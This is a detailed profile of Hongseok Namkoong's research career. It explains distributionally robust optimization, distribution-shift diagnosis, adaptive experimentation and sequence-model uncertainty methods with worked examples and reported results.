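# Hongseok Namkoong: from a Stanford doctorate with John Duchi to Columbia Business School

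## KAIST and the Stanford doctorate, 2013–2019

Hongseok Namkoong is a researcher in machine learning and operations research who joined the Decision, Risk, and Operations division of Columbia Business School in 2020. He works on a common problem in deploying models, which is that the data a model is used on rarely match the data it was trained on. He began this work as a doctoral student at Stanford.

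According to his curriculum vitae (Namkoong, 2025), Namkoong graduated from KAIST, the South Korean science and technology university, in 2013 with a degree in industrial engineering and mathematics, first in his class in the School of Engineering. A Samsung Fellowship supported him from 2013 to 2018. At Stanford he earned a master's in statistics in 2017 and a PhD in Management Science and Engineering in 2019.

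John Duchi and Peter Glynn jointly advised Namkoong. His CV names them both, and the Stanford library's record of his thesis, *Reliable machine learning via distributional robustness* (2019), lists them as degree supervisors. Duchi, who brought expertise in statistics and optimization, arrived at Stanford in September 2014 as an assistant professor of statistics and electrical engineering. Duchi (2025) lists Namkoong as starting with him that year, earlier than any other former student on the list. Glynn, of Management Science and Engineering, is an applied probabilist who studies random processes such as queues and simulations. From 2015 to 2018, the two professors shared a Toyota research grant titled "Uncertainty on Uncertainty and Robustness".

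### From the average case to the worst case

Most machine learning models are trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM). The trainer collects n cases, defines a loss that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on each case, and picks the θ with the lowest average loss. Every case carries the same weight, 1/n, so a model can have a low average loss while failing badly on a small part of the data.

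ERM also assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the training cases. A distribution shift occurs when they don't. If a hospital starts to admit older patients, the mix of inputs changes, but a patient with given symptoms has the same prospects as before. This is an X-shift, or covariate shift. If a new treatment changes those prospects, the same input tends to have a different outcome, which is a Y|X-shift.

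Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single average by a worst case. The trainer considers every distribution within a set distance r of the training data and picks the model whose average loss is lowest under the least favourable of them:

minimize over θ: max { E_P[loss(θ)] : D(P, P̂) ≤ r }

Here P̂ is the distribution that gives each training case weight 1/n, and D measures the distance. Operations researchers, including Aharon Ben-Tal, had already worked out how to solve many problems of this form. It was much less clear what a trainer gains statistically by solving them and how large r should be. Namkoong and his advisors worked on these questions.

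The choice of D and r determines what the method protects against, and it differs across the three parts of the thesis. Part one allows small reweightings of the training data, with an r that shrinks as data accumulate. Part two enlarges the set to include whole subpopulations. Part three uses Wasserstein distances, which allow cases absent from the training data.

### The worst case as a variance penalty

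Part one uses the chi-square divergence, a member of the family of f-divergences. An f-divergence takes the ratio of the weights that two distributions give to each case, puts it through a convex function f that equals zero at a ratio of 1, and averages the results. With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², and with weights p₁, …, pₙ in place of the equal weights 1/n, the limit on distance becomes

(1/2n) Σ (n·pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ/n

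where ρ sets how far the weights may stray. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, proved that the worst-case average loss then has a simple form:

worst case = average + √(2ρ·Var/n)

Var is the variance of the loss across the n cases, and the formula is exact as long as no weight has to turn negative.

The proof starts by writing each weight as 1/n plus a deviation uᵢ. The deviations sum to zero, and the limit on distance caps the sum of their squares at 2ρ/n². If zᵢ is the loss on case i and z̄ is the average loss, the deviations add Σ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄) to the average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(2ρ·Var/n). It reaches this value when each uᵢ is proportional to zᵢ − z̄, so the worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss.

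Take n = 100, ρ = 2 and two candidate models.

| Model | Loss on the 100 cases | Average | Variance | Worst-case average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 on 10 cases, 0 on 90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.12 on every case | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

The penalty for A is √(2 · 2 · 0.09/100) = 0.06. The worst-case weights raise each of the ten failures from 0.010 to 0.016 and lower each of the other 90 cases to about 0.0093, so every weight stays positive. The formula would fail here only for ρ above 450, where it would put A's worst case above 1 even though no single case has a loss above 1. Reweighting does not change B's loss, which is the same in every case, so DRO picks B even though ERM picks A.

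That preference depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, A's penalty falls to about 0.019 and its worst case to 0.119, so DRO picks A as well. In this form, DRO mainly guards against the chance that a small sample makes a model look better than it is. It protects much less against lasting changes in the data, and Namkoong tested DRO methods on real data shifts only later, at Columbia.

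Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil had earlier proposed penalizing variance, but the variance of the loss is generally not convex in θ even when the loss is, so a solver can get stuck in a local minimum. The worst-case average is convex whenever the loss is, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. DRO therefore gives nearly the same penalty in a form that standard solvers can handle. In 2017, the paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

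Duchi and Namkoong built an example, which they called specially constructed, in which the task is to estimate a median. The robust estimate's excess loss falls at the rate log n/n, while ERM's falls no faster than 1/√n. DRO cannot beat ERM everywhere, and they also gave a section to the opposite case. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, ordinary least squares, which is a form of ERM, is essentially optimal. In general the robust estimate has a bias that grows with ρ, though in that regression case the bias vanishes in large samples.

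One of their experiments on real data was to predict whether the HIV-1 virus cuts a given protein sequence. Of the 6,590 sequences, 1,360 belonged to the rarer "cut" class. Over 50 random splits into training and test data, ERM misclassified 18.8% of the rare class and 3.2% of the common one. With the penalty at ρ = 10,000, the error rates were 14.7% and 3.3%. The average logistic loss, which ERM minimizes in training, rose on the test data from 0.17 to 0.30 even though fewer sequences were misclassified, and the two wrote that they could not explain this.

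The pattern was similar on 804,414 Reuters news documents. Recall for Economics, the rarest of four categories, rose from 67.6% under ERM to 76.8% at ρ = 100,000, while precision fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. At ρ = 1,000,000, precision fell to 74.8%. These values of ρ exceed the number of training cases and are far above the ρ = 2 used in the example. Namkoong and Duchi found the useful range by trying several values.

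### Choosing ρ and keeping the computation cheap

In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, first posted in 2016, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2021) showed that ρ sets the confidence level of an interval for the lowest average loss that any model in a class could reach on the population from which the data were sampled. The upper end of the interval is the minimum over all models of the worst-case average loss, and the lower end is the minimum of the best-case average loss, with both cases taken over the same set of reweightings. If ρ is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (3.84 for a 95% interval), the probability that the interval contains the true value tends to exactly 1 − α as n grows.

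Their divergence lacks the factor ½, so their ρ is twice the ρ of the variance formula. The example's ρ = 2 corresponds to 4 on their scale, which is close to 3.84, and the penalty of 0.06 on model A is two standard errors. So the robust objective is roughly the upper end of a familiar confidence interval, and computing it doesn't require a separate estimate of the variance.

The two-sided result requires a unique best model. It extends from independent samples to dependent data, including many Markov chains, an area of Glynn's expertise. With small samples, the interval is narrower than the one from the usual normal approximation, and in simulations it contained the true value less often than it should have. The Applied Probability Society of INFORMS, the international association for operations research, gave the work its best student paper award in 2018.

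Reweighting the whole data set at every step is impractical for large data sets. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent uses one case per step, but the obvious way to adapt it to DRO fails because the variance of the gradients becomes extremely large. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses the model to minimize the loss and the other chooses the weights to maximize it. At each step, the algorithm draws one case according to the current weights, adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that case, and raises the case's weight in proportion to its loss.

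The new weights must then return to the permitted set, which is the slow part because a naive projection touches all n of them. Namkoong and Duchi kept the weights in a balanced binary search tree in which every node stores sums over the branches below it. With those sums, a step takes on the order of log n operations in addition to computing the gradient. A tree over the 723,969 Reuters documents in their training set has about 20 levels. On that data, the algorithm quickly came within about 2% of the optimum, but plain gradient descent, which processes every case at each step, eventually reached a lower loss.

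### Groups that leave

A set that shrinks as n grows is unsuitable when the concern is a group of users who remain a minority however much data arrive. Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang (2018) studied that case in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Tatsunori Hashimoto was then a postdoctoral researcher under Duchi and Percy Liang.

They consider a service, such as a speech recognizer, whose owner repeatedly retrains it on its current users. Each round, a group gains a fixed number of newcomers and keeps a fraction of its members that depends on how well the model serves them. A group with high loss shrinks, so it counts for less in the next average, and the next model serves it even worse. This can happen even from a fair start. For example, suppose two equally large groups sit at −1 and +1, and a model must output one number, with each group's loss equal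 to its distance from that number. An output of zero treats both groups alike, but once one group has one more user than the other, ERM outputs that group's position.

The remedy is to keep the size of the ball fixed. If every group makes up at least a share α of the users, a chi-square ball of radius (1/α − 1)² around the whole population contains each group's distribution. The worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on every group's loss, and the owner can compute it without demographic labels. For α = 0.2 the radius is 16, compared with 0.04 in the same units for the ball in the example with models A and B. In practice, the training procedure ignores cases with a loss below some threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it, so it focuses on the people the model serves worst.

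Hashimoto and colleagues first ran a simulation with two groups, each of which gained 1,000 newcomers per round and lost members in proportion to its error rate. Under ERM, the group that had become the minority rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds in most runs, whereas under DRO accuracy held at about 80%.

To test the approach with people, they trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. The systems were simple even for the time, predicting each word only from the one before it. The team built ten of them, one for each combination of five dialect mixes and two training methods. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets from one dialect, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The team fed the 1,000 responses into its model of how users leave,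 because a live experiment over many rounds would have been too expensive. In the resulting projection, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority.

These are projections from a single round of answers, and the workers stood in for speakers of a dialect by copying its tweets. The four judged the method unsuitable for decisions on loans, admissions or criminality, because the group that DRO protects may not be the one that has suffered discrimination. They also acknowledged that DRO gives extra weight to corrupted data with high losses, because it cannot distinguish them from a neglected minority. The paper was runner-up for the best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018. Duchi and Namkoong meanwhile worked on the general theory of uniform performance across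 subpopulations, which they published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021.

### Perturbed inputs

Reweighting the training data cannot produce new cases, such as images that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier changes its answer. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore used a different measure of the distance between distributions, the Wasserstein distance. In their version, it is the smallest average squared distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

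Each training step takes a case z₀ and searches for the altered case z that maximizes

loss(θ; z) − γ·cost(z, z₀)

and then updates the model on z instead of z₀. The number γ is the price of movement. If the loss is smooth and γ exceeds the constant that measures its smoothness, the cost term outweighs any upward curvature of the loss. The search then has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. This is what makes a certificate possible: for any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the true one, the average loss is at most γρ, plus the average of the maximized quantity over the training data, plus an error that shrinks as 1/√n.

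The guarantee covers only small perturbations. A high γ penalizes movement heavily, so the altered cases stay close to the originals. With a low γ, the search can have many peaks, and the method becomes what Sinha and colleagues call "another heuristic". The guarantee also requires smooth networks. The researchers proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with the popular ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero. The error term can also be too large for the guarantee to be useful for deep networks in security-critical settings.

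On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, all five training methods they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on clean images. Their method made the fewest errors under small attacks. When they trained and attacked with larger perturbations, the search was no longer guaranteed to have a single peak on more than 10% of the training images. Other methods did better against the largest attacks. Training took five to ten times as long as ERM, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

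A second experiment was closer to distribution shift in the everyday sense. The three trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the physics. In 1,000 trials, each capped at 400 steps, the ordinary and robust versions both lasted about 400 steps in the original environment. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary version averaged 150 steps and the robust one 334. With a pole half as long, they averaged 245 and 400, and with gravity five times as strong, 190 and 399. The International Conference on Learning Representations chose the paper for a full oral presentation in 2018, a selection that, by Namkoong's account, went to 2% of submissions.

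Two more conference papers from these years grew out of work with Duchi's group. One, at ICML 2017, adapted sampling probabilities to speed up optimization. The other, with Riccardo Volpi as joint first author, used adversarially altered training data to help models perform on kinds of data they had never seen. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues estimated how often a complete self-driving system would crash in simulated highway traffic. By steering the simulation towards rare, dangerous situations and correcting for the resulting bias, they got their estimates 2 to 20 times faster than with plain random sampling.

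## Facebook and the first years at Columbia, 2019–2023

After his doctorate, Namkoong spent a year at Facebook as a research scientist in Core Data Science, working with the adaptive experimentation team. He then joined Columbia as an assistant professor in the Decision, Risk, and Operations division, which studies how organizations should allocate scarce resources under uncertainty, such as how much stock to hold or how many staff to assign to a queue. The division shares the initials DRO with distributionally robust optimization, and Namkoong has put "DRO squared" on a title slide.

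His work suits the division because he treats a model as one step in an operation. He drew this process in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, slides from about April 2024, running from data collection through training, testing and experiments to monitoring. He marked training as the step that gets most attention in machine learning research.

### Experiments in a few large batches

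Companies usually test a product change by splitting users at random between versions and comparing the results. In adaptive experimentation, they run the test in rounds and use early results to assign more of the later participants to promising versions. Researchers call this a bandit problem and each version an arm. They often judge an algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm, and try to prove that regret grows slowly over a very long run.

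Namkoong left Facebook thinking that companies rarely use these algorithms because they are hard to implement and often perform poorly. Many of the algorithms reassign users one at a time, but in practice outcomes arrive late and engineers may be willing to change the assignment only a handful of times. Guarantees about long-run performance are of little use in an experiment with five rounds.

Even Thompson sampling, one of the most popular bandit algorithms, is awkward to deploy. It draws one plausible state of the world at random and takes the action that is best in that state. If the data so far make it 70% likely that version A beats version B, the algorithm picks A 70% of the time and B the rest of the time, so it keeps learning about B. With a large model, drawing the state and finding the best action can both be slow, and the user has to wait while they happen.

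In *Distilled Thompson Sampling* (2020), Namkoong, with Samuel Daulton and Eytan Bakshy of Facebook, moved the full Thompson sampler offline. After each batch of data, their method updates the sampler on a separate machine and simulates the actions it would choose for many users. It then trains a small neural network to imitate those choices. When a real user arrives, the network outputs a probability for each action and the system draws one. The simulation requires only the users' features, which a large internet service already has.

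The network's mistakes change the data from which the sampler learns next, so errors could build up. The three proved that this does not happen on average across all the states of the world that the algorithm considers possible at the start. The network's average regret stays within the known bounds for Thompson sampling, plus a term that adds up the imitation errors from each round. They conjectured that small errors can still compound in the worst single state.

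They tested the method on 8 million logged Facebook video uploads. For each upload, the algorithm chose one of seven quality settings based on 38 features of the video and the connection. The reward for a successful upload increased with quality, and a failed upload received no reward. The imitating network had about the same regret as the Thompson samplers it copied, and it cut the time per decision from 1.6–1.9 milliseconds to 0.17. On a problem with 20 possible doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the time fell from 4.0–4.8 milliseconds to about 0.18. The gain was much smaller over a version of Thompson sampling that picks at random among several stored networks, which took only 0.24 milliseconds on the video data but uses far more memory. The video test used past records, so it did not show how well the method would work in live use.

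Faster decisions do not help an experimenter who can reassign users only a few times. For that case, Che and Namkoong (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale*, used a basic fact of statistics. In a large batch, the average result of an arm roughly follows a normal distribution, whatever the individual results look like. The experimenter therefore needs only a belief about each arm's average, with a mean and a variance. After m observations of an arm whose individual results have variance s², the belief tightens by the rule

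1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + m/s²

This is slow in one of their test settings, where the arms' true success rates typically lie within 0.03 of 0.5. Because s² is about 0.25, 100 observations reduce the uncertainty about an arm only from 0.03 to about 0.026. If the experiment has ten batches of 100 observations, splitting them evenly among ten arms gives each arm only 100 observations in total.

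Ethan Che, then a doctoral student at Columbia, and Namkoong got the best results from an algorithm they named Residual Horizon Optimization. Before each batch, it searches for the single split of all remaining observations among the arms that would lead to the best expected choice of arm at the end. It uses that split for the next batch only, then updates its estimates and repeats the search. The probabilities are the same for every user in a batch, so the system doesn't have to compute anything while users wait.

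The algorithm came first in 493 of 640 simulated problems, or 77%. Its competitors included versions of Thompson sampling that were given the exact distribution of individual rewards. It also did better than carefully tuned reinforcement learning methods, some of which accounted for what later data would show. Che and Namkoong proved that in their normal approximation it always beats an even split, the usual practice. In the simulations, however, it started with the correct mean and spread of the arms' true averages. Users would have to estimate these from earlier experiments, which is more realistic for a platform that has run thousands than for a hospital running its first.

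### Averaging large image models

In 2022, Namkoong returned to distribution shift in two papers on large image models, written with Mitchell Wortsman, Ludwig Schmidt and others. Both papers start with a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions. Such a model can sort images into categories without training for that particular task, which is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning, or further training on one task, makes the model more accurate on that task but can make it less reliable on images of a different kind.

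"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" deals with this loss by averaging the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from before and after fine-tuning. "Model soups" averages the weights of several models fine-tuned with different settings. The result is a single model, so it takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals, whereas the usual way to combine models is to run all of them on each image and pool their answers.

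Wortsman is the first author of both papers, usually the person who did most of the work, and Schmidt is the last, usually the senior researcher. Namkoong's CV lists him as tenth of eleven authors on the first paper and seventh of eleven on the second, but does not describe his contributions. The fine-tuning paper was a best paper finalist at the 2022 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Namkoong also received an Amazon Research Award that year.

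On the slide that cites the two papers, Namkoong wrote, "Algorithmic interventions do not provide robustness; only larger training data does". This is an odd claim to make beside a paper on robust fine-tuning, which is an algorithmic intervention, though it works by preserving what a model learned from a very large data set. He then noted that data are expensive, so a modeller has to know which data to collect. The right data to collect depend on what has gone wrong with the model.

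### Splitting up a fall in performance

DRO prepares a model for every shift within a set distance, so the trainer does not need to know which one will occur. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) explains drops in performance after a shift has happened. Tiffany Cai, a doctoral student in statistics at Columbia, wrote it with Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky, who worked at Google. Their method, DISDE, splits a drop in performance into three parts: more frequent hard cases, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and inputs that were rare or absent in training.

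The difficulty is that nobody can compare how a model does on 70-year-olds before and after a shift if the training data contain no 70-year-olds. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a "shared" population, made up of the kinds of people who are common in both data sets. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the training and target data, its share of this population is proportional to

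p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is small whenever either frequency is small.

The following case is invented. A bank trains a model to predict who will repay a loan, then uses it in a new region.

| Age | Share in training | Share in target | Share in shared population | Error rate in training | Error rate in target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
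| 30 to 60 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Over 60 | 0% | 50% | 0% | unknown | 40% |

The average error rises from 15% in training to 35% in the new region. DISDE gets from one to the other in three steps:

1. Keep the training error rates but switch to the shared population. The error rises from 15% to 18%, because the harder middle group now counts for more. These 3 points are an X-shift, and reweighting the existing data may be enough to deal with it.
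2. Keep the shared population but switch to the target error rates. The error rises to 28%. These 10 points are a Y|X-shift, since people of the same age now behave differently. The bank needs new data from the region, or a new input that explains the difference.
3. Keep the target error rates but switch to the target population. The error rises to 35%. The last 7 points are an X-shift caused by the over-60s, and the remedy is to collect data on them.

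Nobody can fill in such a table by hand for dozens of inputs, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess from the inputs whether a case comes from the training or the target data. Each training case then gets a weight equal to the probability that it came from the target data, and each target case gets a weight equal to the probability that it came from the training data. They correct for any difference in size between the two data sets. In the invented case, a training customer aged 30 to 60 has a weight of 0.5 and one under 30 has a weight of 0.25, which reproduces the 60:40 split. The method needs outcomes from the target population, but only enough to evaluate a model, which can take far fewer than training one.

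The three researchers tried this on census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia without information on education, and its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a Y|X-shift. When they added education and retrained the model, still using only West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

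In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. DISDE attributed most of the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs, and using data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were instead over-represented in the training data, a larger part of the drop came from hard cases becoming more frequent, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. They built all of these shifts themselves, so they knew the right answers in advance. An analyst who finds a large Y|X-shift still has to guess which input is missing.

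In a less contrived test, models trained on satellite images from before 2013 had to classify land use in images from 2016 onwards. DANN, a well-known method that trains a network so that its internal features look alike in old and new images, did no better than ERM. DISDE showed that DANN had reduced the loss from shifts in the features, as intended, but that the relation between features and land use had become less stable.

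Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two X-shift parts is somewhat arbitrary. They tried some other definitions of the shared population, and their conclusions changed little. Missing outcomes are a harder problem, because a bank may wait years to learn who repays. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They point out that the same shift in inputs can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. In their experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally gave better estimates of a model's performance.

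### WhyShift and the case against DRO

DISDE made it possible to measure how common different shifts are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did so for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Jiashuo Liu and Peng Cui were at Tsinghua University, and Tianyu Wang was at Columbia with Namkoong. Their testbed, WhyShift, used five data sets on income, health insurance, residential moves, taxi trips and road accidents. The first version covered 86,000 model configurations, and a later revision covered 60,000.

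They found 169 pairs of places or periods where a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points from the first to the second. Y|X-shifts were the main cause in about 80% of them. The four suspect that tables often leave out things that matter, such as local economic conditions. A photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so strong Y|X-shifts are less likely with images. This would explain why machine learning researchers, who often work with images, had concentrated on X-shifts.

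The type of shift also affects how well a model's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on new data. Researchers had found that image models with the best accuracy on the original data also tend to do best on new data. When Liu and colleagues simulated an X-shift in age, accuracy on the original data explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. For income models moved from California to Puerto Rico, where Y|X-shifts dominated, it explained 19%. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), from Schmidt's group, however, the two accuracies were correlated across 15 tasks. The pattern can therefore hold for tabular data too, and WhyShift's result depends on which shifts are studied.

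The Puerto Rico case shows how a diagnosis can help fix a model. The income model's accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each place and looked for the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were women over 30 with a college education and a full-time job in fields such as management, law and teaching. Many such jobs depend on language, and the data included a variable for English ability that the model had not used. Adding it reduced the fall from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

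DRO did poorly in these comparisons. In the latest version of WhyShift, from August 2025, Liu and colleagues cover eight data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, and the robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt had reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from more than 340,000 configurations. They found that ensembles of decision trees, which are standard for tabular data, performed well on subgroups even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

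To find out why, Namkoong and his co-authors analysed 10,000 DRO models. The choice between trees, linear models and neural networks mattered most, and the tuning method also mattered a lot. DRO researchers spend most of their effort on the distance measure and the radius, but the effects of these varied from task to task. DRO did not reliably achieve good accuracy even in the worst-off state, which is close to what it is supposed to protect. The worst-case distributions did not resemble real states. When DRO built one from Californian data, even a model trained on California had low accuracy on it.

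This is a serious problem for the programme of Namkoong's thesis, though not for its theorems. The variance formula describes the error that comes from a limited sample, and it holds regardless of what happens in Puerto Rico. The evidence undermines the hope that a ball around the training data, chosen for mathematical convenience, will contain the shifts that matter without containing many that never happen. Namkoong makes this criticism himself. He wants researchers to design the set of distributions from observed shifts, but his attempts have had mixed results. When he limited DRO to the variables that had shifted most, performance varied a lot with the variables he selected.

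He still defends DRO when the likely shift is easy to describe, as with fairness across demographic groups. He also uses it to check conclusions instead of training models. For example, researchers studying whether enrolment in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, changes how often people visit a doctor can estimate the smallest average effect in any subpopulation of a given size. He gives an example in which the finding no longer holds for some subpopulation that makes up 80% of the participants. Considering the worst case is useful here because readers want to know how easily a finding could fail. Some users may also accept less accurate predictions overall in return for better results in the worst case. In one test, trees trained on a worst-case distribution did better in the worst of 50 states, but their overall accuracy fell a lot.

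Another defence is that DRO has been too hard to use. Namkoong, Liu, Wang, Henry Lam and Jose Blanchet released a Python library for it in 2025, and in the accompanying paper, *DRO* (2025), they blame its limited adoption on the lack of general, practical software. Each combination of model and distance can require its own reformulation before a computer can solve it. The lack of software may well explain why few companies have tried DRO, but it does not explain the results of WhyShift, which had working code for every method it tested.

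## Research on uncertainty and language models since 2024

In December 2024, Namkoong wrote on his homepage that AI systems are everywhere but "extrapolate unreliably". He argued that to make them safer and more capable, researchers must get them to recognise their uncertainty and act to reduce it. WhyShift had shown how hard it is to prepare a model in advance for shifts in data. In the newer work, the model is meant to identify what information it lacks and then collect it.

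Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information, is different from chance. A tutoring program may be unable to predict whether a new student will answer a question correctly because it has seen few of the student's answers, or because the student often guesses. Asking the student more questions improves the prediction only in the first case.

### Predicting the missing data

The traditional Bayesian approach starts with a hidden quantity, such as a student's ability. The modeller specifies how likely each value is (the prior) and how each value would produce answers. This is hard for something as complicated as a patient's mental state, and nobody can check the result directly because the hidden quantity is never observed.

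Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, went back to an idea that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s. De Finetti treated uncertainty as coming from observations that nobody has made yet. A teacher who had seen a student's answers to every possible question would have no epistemic uncertainty left. The method has five steps:

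1. Train an autoregressive sequence model on many past sequences, such as the answers of earlier students, to predict each item from those before it.
2. Give the model the items observed so far in a new case.
3. Draw the next item at random from the model's prediction, add it to the sequence, and continue until the sequence is long.
4. Calculate the quantity of interest, such as the share of correct answers, from the completed sequence.
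5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The spread of the results measures the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 3 of 4 flips, and every possible bias was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). After h heads in n flips, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 4/6 here. If the next flip is drawn with that probability, the prediction then rises to 5/7 after heads or falls to 4/7 after tails. Because early draws change later predictions in this way, different completed sequences settle at different shares of heads.

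Across many long completions, these shares follow a Beta(4,2) distribution, with density 20p³(1 − p), which is exactly what a traditional Bayesian would calculate for the coin's bias. Its mean is 2/3 and its standard deviation is 0.18, and about 19% of the completions contain more tails than heads. After 300 heads in 400 flips, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 0.75, not very far from 2/3, but the standard deviation of the shares is only about 0.02. Most of the epistemic uncertainty about the coin is gone, though the next flip is still a matter of chance.

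Because the model predicts observable data, a researcher can test it by hiding some of the data and measuring how well the model predicts it. Training already minimizes this prediction loss, and Ye and Namkoong showed that the loss also controls the quality of the uncertainty estimates. They claimed little originality, crediting de Finetti and calling their main observation tautological, and they described their contribution as conceptual rather than practical.

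Many earlier researchers had looked only at a model's prediction of the next item. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) used two coins to show what this misses. Coin A is fair, while coin B always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. Both have a 1/2 probability of landing heads on the next flip, so predicting that flip alone can't distinguish them. Over many flips, A's share of heads is close to 1/2, while B's is either 0 or 1. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should flip B first, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to A. Over 100 flips, this gives an average of 74.75 heads, compared with 50 from A alone.

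Mittal and colleagues also proved that in some problems, Thompson sampling based only on the next outcome keeps losing reward at a constant rate. A single simulated outcome contains chance variation that never shrinks, so the algorithm continues to pick the worse option even with plenty of data. In a simulated choice between two options over 100 rounds, generating long sequences reduced regret by up to 60%. In choosing which cases to label, it gave the same predictive performance with just over a tenth as many labels. Both tests used synthetic data.

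### When order matters

The method is valid only if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of a sequence has the same probability. The coin model meets this condition. For example, after the first four flips, heads then tails has probability 2/3 · 2/7 = 4/21, and tails then heads has probability 1/3 · 4/7 = 4/21. A student who learns during the test would violate it, because late answers would differ systematically from early ones.

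Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually take the order of their inputs into account. Ye and Namkoong tried shuffling the training data, penalizing dependence on order, and changing the attention mask, which determines which other items the network can use when it processes each item. Changing the mask worked best and produced large gains with a model that had 41 times fewer parameters.

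In 2025, Mittal and colleagues, including Namkoong, proved that this mask and similar ones from other groups do not guarantee exchangeability. The masks make each prediction independent of the order of earlier items. Exchangeability also requires the current prediction to equal the probability-weighted average of the possible next predictions, as it does for the coin: 2/3 · 5/7 + 1/3 · 4/7 = 2/3.

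Their counterexample uses three coin flips. The model gives heads a probability of 2/3 on each of the first two flips, independently. On the third, the probability of tails equals the share of heads so far. Swapping the first two flips doesn't change the third prediction. But heads, heads, tails has probability 2/3 · 2/3 · 1 = 4/9, while tails, heads, heads has probability 1/3 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/9.

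The special mask brought no practical benefit in their tests either. With the standard mask, which lets each item use only earlier ones, the model did about 10% better on sequences longer than those in training and learned up to 20% more efficiently. It could also reuse earlier calculations, which reduces the work of generating T items from the order of T³ to T². But the standard mask does not guarantee exchangeability, so the group still has no architecture that does.

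### Choosing actions

Thompson sampling draws a plausible state of the world, and a data set with its missing values filled in can serve as that draw. Tiffany Cai, Namkoong, Daniel Russo of Columbia and Kelly Zhang, now at Imperial College London, developed this idea in 2024 for problems where all users are alike. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extended it to users with different features.

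Their main example is a news site that publishes new articles every day. The method represents the problem as a table with a row for each user and a column for each article, where each cell records whether that user would click on that article. The site shows each user one article, so it sees only one cell per row. When a user arrives, the algorithm fills in all the missing cells, including those for users who have already left, with a sequence model trained on earlier days. It then fits a rule for matching articles to users, treating the generated cells as real data, and shows the article that the rule picks. The user's response replaces a generated cell, and the process repeats for the next user. The site can add resource limits or fairness requirements to the rule without changing the rest of the method.

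Zhang and colleagues proved that the average regret per user is at most

√(A·H/(2T)) + √(2·excess loss)

where A is the number of articles and T the number of users. H measures how uncertain the best choices are at the start, given the users' features and the articles' text. The excess loss is the gap between the sequence model's prediction loss and that of a perfect model. The first term shrinks as users arrive if H grows more slowly than T, but the second does not.

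The bound connects better prediction to better decisions, but it can be very loose because the excess loss is a sum over every cell of the table. With 10 articles and 500 users there are 5,000 cells, so an average excess of 0.0001 per cell makes the second term equal to 1. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

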